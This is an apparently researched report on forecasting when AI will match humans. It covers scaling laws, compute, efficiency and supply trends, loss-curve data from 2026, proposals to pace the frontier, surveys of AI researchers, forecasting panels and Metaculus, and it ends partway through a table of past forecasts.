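L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

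L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because human writing is never fully predictable. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. That lowers the loss by less than 4%, to 1.86, and the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.05.

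Such small drops can still matter a lot. The average covers every token, including many easy ones and many that no one could guess, so a tiny drop in the average may include a large drop on the few tokens that determine whether a proof or a program works.

The law doesn't predict when particular skills will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Benchmark scores are more predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula can predict scores on several popular benchmarks from the training budget, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. But this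 requires an existing benchmark with a record of scores, and no formula relates loss to the ability to do work such as running a hospital ward.

### Four sources of progress

Progress since 2020 has come from more training compute, more efficient algorithms and data, reinforcement learning, and more computation at answering time.

The compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that it grew 3.5 times a year, by multiplying growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in computation per dollar (1.35 times). On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth came from higher spending, which can't keep rising indefinitely.

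The growth has also been uneven. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the training that follows pretraining, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains.

Efficiency is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that all seem to show the required compute halving every six to eight months. It argues that two are misleading and that the third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models on the outputs of large ones.

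A direct experiment gives a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of the public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

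That is probably too low for frontier models. The largest training runs in the experiment used about one two-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and companies don't publish their best methods. Patel and Han also point out that many design improvements mainly made huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. However, careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones.

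Reinforcement learning is inefficient in one sense, because each attempt gives the model very little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that one token of pretraining text can reveal up to about 16 bits. A pass or fail mark reveals at most one bit, even after an attempt that took 100,000 tokens. Those few bits have still been very valuable, because the model is rewarded for finishing a task rather than just predicting text. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute, a company can expand it a hundredfold while only doubling the total. After that, expanding it further is as expensive as expanding pretraining.

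Improving scores by using more computation at answering time also takes large increases. On many reasoning tests, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation per answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. At 4.6 times a year, capacity would grow a hundredfold in about three years, but more users and more agents will take up part of the increase.

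| Input | Growth per year | Period | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training leading models | 3.5 to 4 times | To 2024–25 (history) | Redwood Research, Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | About 2.5 times | 2024 to 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | August 2024 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Spending on compute, Anthropic | 4 times | To late 2026 | Epoch AI |
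| Spending on compute, OpenAI | 3 times | To late 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of pretraining, small models | 1.9 times | 2019 to 2025 (history) | Calculated from Patel and Han |
| Efficiency, broader estimates | Several times, possibly 10 or more | Varies | Epoch AI |

### The faster fall in pretraining error

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret (Pachocki, 2026). The models were all measured before reinforcement learning, on the same set of the company's own code. Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven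 times as fast. Other reasonable fits show loss falling four to ten times as fast after the change.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI found that progress on its Capabilities Index sped up over the same period. So reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must have produced most of OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025.

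One explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent rate. Over the whole period from 2022, loss fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one.

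Some of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change, in 2024, can't have caused a break in 2026, but it might have hidden earlier progress and made the old line look too flat. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, objected that newer models train more on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. This seems less serious because Ivanov checked 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and his results hardly changed when he used web text instead of code.

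Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable. The difference in shape still supports the catching-up explanation for at least part of the break in OpenAI's curve.

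METR published a further note on December 5 about why neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. They present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits with the experience of Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised its models' scores on Epoch's index but had almost no effect on loss.

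The finding is therefore weaker evidence for forecasting dates than "seven times faster" suggests. It does count against the view, common in 2025, that pretraining had no room left to improve.

### What could run short

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

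AI companies can expand their computing power faster than the chip supply grows only by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Suppose the share was 25%. If the three companies' compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it by about the end of 2028. If their compute grew threefold a year instead, this would take nearly ten years.

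Memory chips are already scarce. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. So far, AI companies have got their memory by outbidding phone makers, but since they start from about half of the supply, this can at most double what they get. Growth beyond that needs new factories or designs that use less memory.

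xAI's Colossus, the largest AI data centre when it opened in 2024, needed about 300 megawatts of electricity. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection from 2025 that the leading system of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 30 times as much and roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. All American AI data centres together used about 5 gigawatts at the time of that estimate.

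Power had not stopped the growth by June 2026, when Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site was still doubling every seven months. Construction time may be a more immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built Colossus in 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion site, which will exceed 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. When sites take this long, a company has to commit money to the next one before it knows whether the last was worth building. If each tenfold increase in computing power took four years instead of two, growth would slow from 3.2 times a year to 1.8.

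**Training data.** Patel and Han estimate that the largest models are pretrained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. Developers can't expand the supply of internet text on demand, and repeating a small, carefully chosen dataset dozens of times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality. A data shortage would reduce the gains from more compute. Under the 2022 formula, if Chinchilla's developers had used ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would have fallen by 0.045, compared with 0.07 if they had increased both model size and data. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would have lowered the loss by only 0.08.

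Companies now also train models on text that other models wrote. Patel and Han did not test how well this works and say they have no particular reason to think progress will stall. OpenAI's results for 2026 suggest that progress hasn't stalled yet. Reinforcement learning eases the data shortage for verifiable tasks, because models generate their own attempts, but it helps much less with work that only people can judge.

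Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, more than double that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Data centres brought in about 93% of the revenue. Because profit was more than half of revenue, chip prices could fall a long way if competition increased, and the same budget would then buy more compute.

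Nvidia's customers are in a weaker position. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, or about two dollars spent for every dollar of revenue. The projected cost of the leading system in 2030 is $200 billion, which equals five years of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI can pay for that only if its revenue grows several times larger or investors keep covering its losses.

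Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. At fourfold growth, the annual figure would be about $2.6 trillion by late 2029, roughly 2% of the world's present economic output. That could make sense if AI were doing a large part of the world's work by then. Otherwise, spending growth will have to slow within a few years, probably before limits on power or data force it to.

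### The forecast for 2030 and the years after it

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, considered limits from power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall", the delay in each training step that adding chips can't remove. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's release, it would reach that level in late 2029.

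Two years later, the forecast looks broadly right about what is physically possible. The largest sites and the leading companies' budgets have grown three- or fourfold a year, though the world's chip supply has grown more slowly. But companies may choose not to do a training run that is feasible, as happened with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, still expected growth to continue to 2030. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace.

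None of this analysis supports training compute growing fourfold a year throughout the 2030s, and slower growth would tend to delay AI milestones. Suppose a milestone requires an unknown increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by efficiency), equally likely to fall anywhere within the next ten tenfold increases. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and the milestone has about an 11% chance of arriving in any given year. If spending then stops growing, training compute grows only as fast as computation per dollar, 1.35-fold a year, and the yearly chance falls to 6%. If efficiency also grows only 1.9-fold, as in Patel and Han's experiment, the chance falls to 4%.

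The assumptions are crude, and some milestones may need only better training methods, with no additional compute. Still, the calculation explains why many forecasts put much of their probability before the early 2030s and spread the rest over many later years. A milestone not reached by the time spending levels off could take much longer.

Better algorithms could make up the difference, but efficiency would have to grow about ninefold a year instead of threefold, and researchers would have to do this without the rapid growth in computing power for experiments that they have now. AI systems that do much of the research themselves might manage it, and this possibility accounts for much of the disagreement between forecasters.

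### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also choose to slow down before any input runs short. OpenAI published its loss data partly for this purpose. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to set safety standards.

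Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. But he considers loss an incomplete basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Among the open-weight models Ivanov analyzed, scores on Epoch's index rose 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Under a limit on loss alone, progress would therefore continue at about half its speed or more (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models, or that it would hold if companies put all their effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover.

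Companies could also cheat. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could otherwise be as capable as its developers like. A limit also wouldn't restrain developers who refuse to sign up to it.

Forecasters can't estimate how likely such an agreement is from scaling laws or chip forecasts, so they have to treat it as a separate uncertainty. It could delay milestones by years. If progress ran at half speed from the start of 2027, a milestone otherwise due at the end of 2029 would arrive at the end of 2032.

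## Surveys of AI researchers

No known formula connects computing power or spending to the ability to do every human job, so those trends alone can't show when AI will be able to do so. Another approach is to ask AI researchers what they expect. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the best-known surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The survey answers are old for this field. The most detailed ones date from October 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model. Respondents knew ChatGPT but had never seen a reasoning model or an agent that could complete a day's work. The latest survey, from December 2024, is two years old.

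### How the surveys work

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50, and about 15% responded, according to its *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to take part.

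The survey assigned questions at random. The question about HLMI, which covers every task, went to 1,714 respondents, and the question about FAOL, which covers every occupation, went to 774. The HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but the FAOL group was not. Respondents in the FAOL group first estimated when four particular jobs would become automatable, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and estimated a date for that too.

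Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL (the fixed-years version).

Grace and colleagues turned each person's three points into a smooth curve that shows the chance of the milestone rising over time. They then averaged the curves:

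F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's estimate of the chance that the milestone arrives within t years, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year when the average, F(t), passes 50%. If three researchers give chances of 2%, 10% and 90% by 2040, the average is 34%, although two of them think the milestone is very unlikely by then.

Averaging the years directly would not work because a few people gave enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in the 2023 answers, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a single answer can't distort their average as much.

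The individual curves are gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but their fitted curve showed 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that fit every point exactly, and the pooled result barely changed.

### The dates

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the 50% dates |
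|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The survey figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) don't really support its description of a consistent shift toward earlier estimates. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at around the middle of the century, the 2016 survey put it later, at 2061, and the 2023 survey put it at 2047. The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released.

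The surveys also cover narrower tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, found that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a high-school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, work in retail by 2031, write a bestseller by 2049 and work as a surgeon by 2053. In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They expected 33 of the survey's 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years, including folding laundry and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a real one by Taylor Swift. The tasks with the latest dates also mixed physical and mental work, including wiring a house and proving publishable theorems.

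"Feasible" was defined broadly here to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, whether or not anyone would try.

The December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and Lean's community certified the proof that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

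### Years or probabilities

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions are two ways of getting the same information, but they produce different curves. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2057. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The effect is just as clear for a single job. When respondents were asked for the chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, their median answer was 50%. But when others were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

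One plausible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to any number in a question. Asking about the next 40 years makes 40 years seem like a reasonable wait. Asking when the chance will reach 90% presupposes that it will, and people who doubt this have to type a very large number to say so. Neither version is obviously better. Grace and colleagues average the two and get 2047, a date that neither group's answers produce.

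Comparisons between years are safer because the wording stayed almost the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 result for both versions combined, 37 years. The move toward earlier dates was therefore probably a real change of opinion.

### Why every job comes seventy years after every task

The gap between the two dates has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, even though doing a whole job is arguably just one more task. The people who answered the two questions were random samples of the same population, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap.

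The gap also appears in the raw 2023 answers, so it is not a product of the averaging. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years version, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume no major disruptions to science, which could explain part of the difference, but not much of it. By 2051, the pooled chance of FAOL is about 20%, while that of HLMI is over 50%. To explain that gap, the FAOL group would have to expect a disaster to stop science in about three-fifths of the futures in which AI would otherwise have succeeded, which is an implausibly high share.

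The 2016 dates count against the suggestion that people picture physical work when they think about occupations, though it looks more promising. Surgery is among the most demanding kinds of physical work, yet respondents expected AI to be capable of it by 2053, eight years before HLMI and 83 years before the automation of all jobs.

The most likely main cause is therefore the order of the questions. The FAOL group had just tried to think of a job that would be hardest for machines. Someone who has just imagined a machine as a psychotherapist or a research mathematician will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who has read only the words "every task". Having a particular job in mind may also make it harder to follow the instruction to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself. AI Impacts could test this by asking the HLMI group to name the hardest task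 they can think of before they answer.

If that explanation is right, it's still unclear which answer to trust. Thinking about hard cases may correct a careless answer, or it may make one stubborn job seem typical. A third method gives a little support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved toward human level since they started working in it. If an area covered a fraction f of the distance in y years, then at the same pace the rest takes

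y × (1 − f) / f

A researcher who saw a third of the distance to human level covered in ten years would expect the rest to take another 20. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI answer than to the FAOL one. But each result covers a single area of AI, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median.

### What Adamczewski changes

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. He also takes the median of the curves at each date instead of the mean.

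| Answers from 2023 | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean (as recalculated by Adamczewski) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

One reason to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers is that readers rarely see the later FAOL date. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. An early announcement of the previous survey, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), also left out the FAOL answers and called this a biased choice.

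Using the median instead of the mean changes the curve most at its two ends. Before about mid-century, most respondents give low chances and a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean up. Much later, most are nearly certain it will have happened, but a minority still say it won't, which pulls the mean down. This is why the pooled 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either question under the old method.

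These choices make a large difference to the estimates for the 2030s. Drawing straight lines between the published points gives a chance of roughly 37% for HLMI by the end of 2039, and 12% for FAOL. With Adamczewski's method, the chance is below 20%. The claim that "AI researchers give a one-in-three chance" therefore relies on the HLMI wording and on the mean.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The median discards anything the optimistic minority may know that the others don't, while the mean gives them too much influence if they answered carelessly. The case for pooling the two questions is stronger, but the pooled result of 2073 doesn't represent either group's answers. He is much more confident that any summary should show how widely the answers vary, which seems right.

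### Disagreement between individuals

Among people who estimated the years until a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% gave 7 or fewer and another 15% gave 50 or more. The middle 70% of answers therefore run from 2030 to 2073, a range of 43 years, while the largest change between surveys was 13 years. For FAOL, the middle 70% of answers run from 20 to 200 years, and the largest change between surveys was 48 years.

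The 2023 report shows a narrow band around the average forecast because the survey had so many respondents. The band shows how precisely the average is estimated, not how much the experts agree. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences in question wording, so it overstates how much two researchers would disagree if they had read the same question.

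Many respondents' estimates of the chance of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 are near zero, and many others' are near 100%. The average curve therefore rises slowly, by only about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110 and far more slowly after that. Because a small change in opinion can move the 50% date by decades, the 48-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is less dramatic than it sounds.

### Who answers, and how much they know

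With a response rate of 15%, the results could be substantially biased. AI Impacts argues that this rate is normal for a survey of this size, citing a similar one by O'Donovan and colleagues that got 4%. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the content annoyed them. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only around a tenth of the people contacted. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They expect HLMI sooner than others do, so a representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date.

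These checks can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. If respondents gave an average chance of 35% by 2043 and everyone else would have said 25%, the true average would be 26.5%. The survey can't rule out a difference that large, but nothing suggests one, and most people's worries about nonresponse concern questions about AI risk rather than dates.

The choice of conferences also matters because none is mainly about robotics, and roboticists know best how hard physical work is for machines. The list also leaves out engineers who build frontier models but don't publish, and economists, who might have useful views on whether machines would be cheaper than workers.

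AI researchers know what current systems fail at and which problems have resisted years of effort, which helps them answer questions about the next few years in their own area. Predicting when machines could do every job also requires knowledge of jobs, robot manufacturing and investment. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack both this knowledge and general forecasting skill. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

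Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions among the surveys' main weaknesses. The answers differ so much that most of them must be far off, whatever the true date is. Combining the answers can give a better estimate than individual ones if their errors cancel out, but errors caused by question wording don't cancel because they push the whole group in the same direction.

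The predictions are also hard to reconcile. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates by 2022 and 2023, yet by 2023 the predicted date for HLMI, when AI could do every task, had moved 14 years earlier. The HLMI date probably reflects a general impression of how fast the field is moving more than estimates for particular tasks.

Researchers' backgrounds seem to influence their forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that respondents from Asia put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving within 30 years, while respondents from North America put the same chance on it arriving within 74 years. The 44-year gap is hard to explain by what they know about AI, because both groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

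### The AAAI survey

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

The question is about a method and includes no date, although sceptics often cite the result as a prediction that AGI is far away. Someone who expects a crucial new idea in 2028 and AGI in 2032 would answer "unlikely", while someone who thinks scaling will succeed in 2150 would answer "likely".

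Two respondents in the 76% can disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Suppose both give scaling a 15% chance of producing AGI by 2040. If one gives new methods an independent 50% chance of doing so, that respondent's overall chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.5, or about 58%. If the other gives new methods a 5% chance, the overall chance is about 19%.

The figure is also a share of people, not a 76% chance that scaling will fail. "Unlikely" could mean a 40% chance to one person and a 1% chance to another.

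The result does show that most of these researchers thought the AI of early 2025 was missing something. But the meaning of "current approaches" changes over time. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning and built agents that keep notes and check their own work, and respondents may disagree about whether this scales up the old approach or replaces it.

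## Forecasting panels and the record of past forecasts

AI Impacts mostly surveyed different people each time, so changes between its surveys could partly reflect who answered. A repeated panel surveys the same people each time, which makes it easier to tell when they have changed their minds. It can also include questions about the next year or two, so researchers can soon check who has been forecasting well.

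### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel like this since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, they include 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

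Experts' professions seem to have little effect on their answers. When the institute compared the expert groups' answers to questions from the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not clearly more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry.

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only desk work and requires an AI system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional at it. Panellists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated the year in which the panel would reach that agreement, assuming it does.

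The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same condition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) reports 2050 as the panel's date without saying that it is the experts' median.

The forecast is noticeably later after allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't. The experts' figures then imply a roughly 20% chance that AI will match top professionals at desk work by 2039, rising to 40% by 2050, 50% in about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't give an exact median. The typical expert must have given a lower chance that AI would match people at all work, including physical work, by 2039.

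The institute's summary doesn't include the public's forecast for when AGI will arrive, but the public expected slower progress than experts on most of the panel's earlier questions. All three groups answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so they may now expect AGI sooner.

In the same wave, the panel again answered a question from summer 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of older technologies. On a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so the increases reflect changes of opinion, though small ones. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

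An earlier tournament helps explain why many forecasters expect a long wait. In 2022 the institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debate in teams for four months and write down their main arguments, which Rose Hadshar has summarised. Those who expected a long wait thought that current methods would need a fundamental breakthrough, that more computing power would not be enough, and that 75 years of optimistic predictions had ignored such difficulties. Those who expected a shorter wait replied that machine learning kept reaching milestones sooner than expected.

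In 2022, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert expected it in 2046. This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty and learn a hard Atari game quickly. Today's models almost certainly meet the knowledge and programming conditions. After the tournament, the institute asked about a standard closer to full parity, which was cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or would change the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 25%. Those answers date from around the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

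### Metaculus

Metaculus hosts several questions about advanced AI with subtly different wording. In July 2026, the estimate on one of them for when machines will "accomplish every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers" was April 11, 2028. The question uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but covers only cognitive tasks, while HLMI normally includes physical work too.

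The site's four-part AGI question does require general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 the site's forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. But over the year to February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

The Metaculus date of 2028 is 22 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median, even though the Metaculus definition is stricter. It requires machines to be better than people at every cognitive task and cheaper, whereas LEAP's definition lets them cost up to five times as much. The definitions therefore can't explain the gap, and the most likely explanation is that different people answered. The question came from participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025. Half of that survey's 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How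 well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and people who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to follow these.

### The 2030 scenarios

In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and match a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. It could make a three-minute song as good as one from a major label, and household robots could load the dishwasher in some modern homes.

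Critics objected that the "slow" scenario was already very advanced, that panellists had no slower option, and that the label would make the faster scenarios seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought it had already come true.

By December 2026, AI was ahead of the slow scenario in mathematics and behind it in robotics. The scenario has AI rarely finding workable new solutions to hard problems, and models have since done far better than that in mathematics. But robots still can't load a dishwasher reliably. A single label for the speed of progress hides this difference, which is crucial to whether AI can match humans at all work.

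The institute also made a mistake in presenting the answers. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In fact the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a different quantity. If p is a forecaster's chance of rapid progress, the share of the panel they should expect to choose "rapid" is

share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

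Here a is the share who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b is the share who would choose it even if progress were not. If a is 90% and b is 10%, an answer of 23% means that p is about 16%. With other values of a and b, p could be higher than 23%, and respondents were not asked for either value.

After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description but can't recover the experts' real probabilities, especially as at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because panellists directly estimate the chance that a majority will agree.

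### How past forecasts turned out

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Too early: Waymo opened to the public in one city in 2020 |
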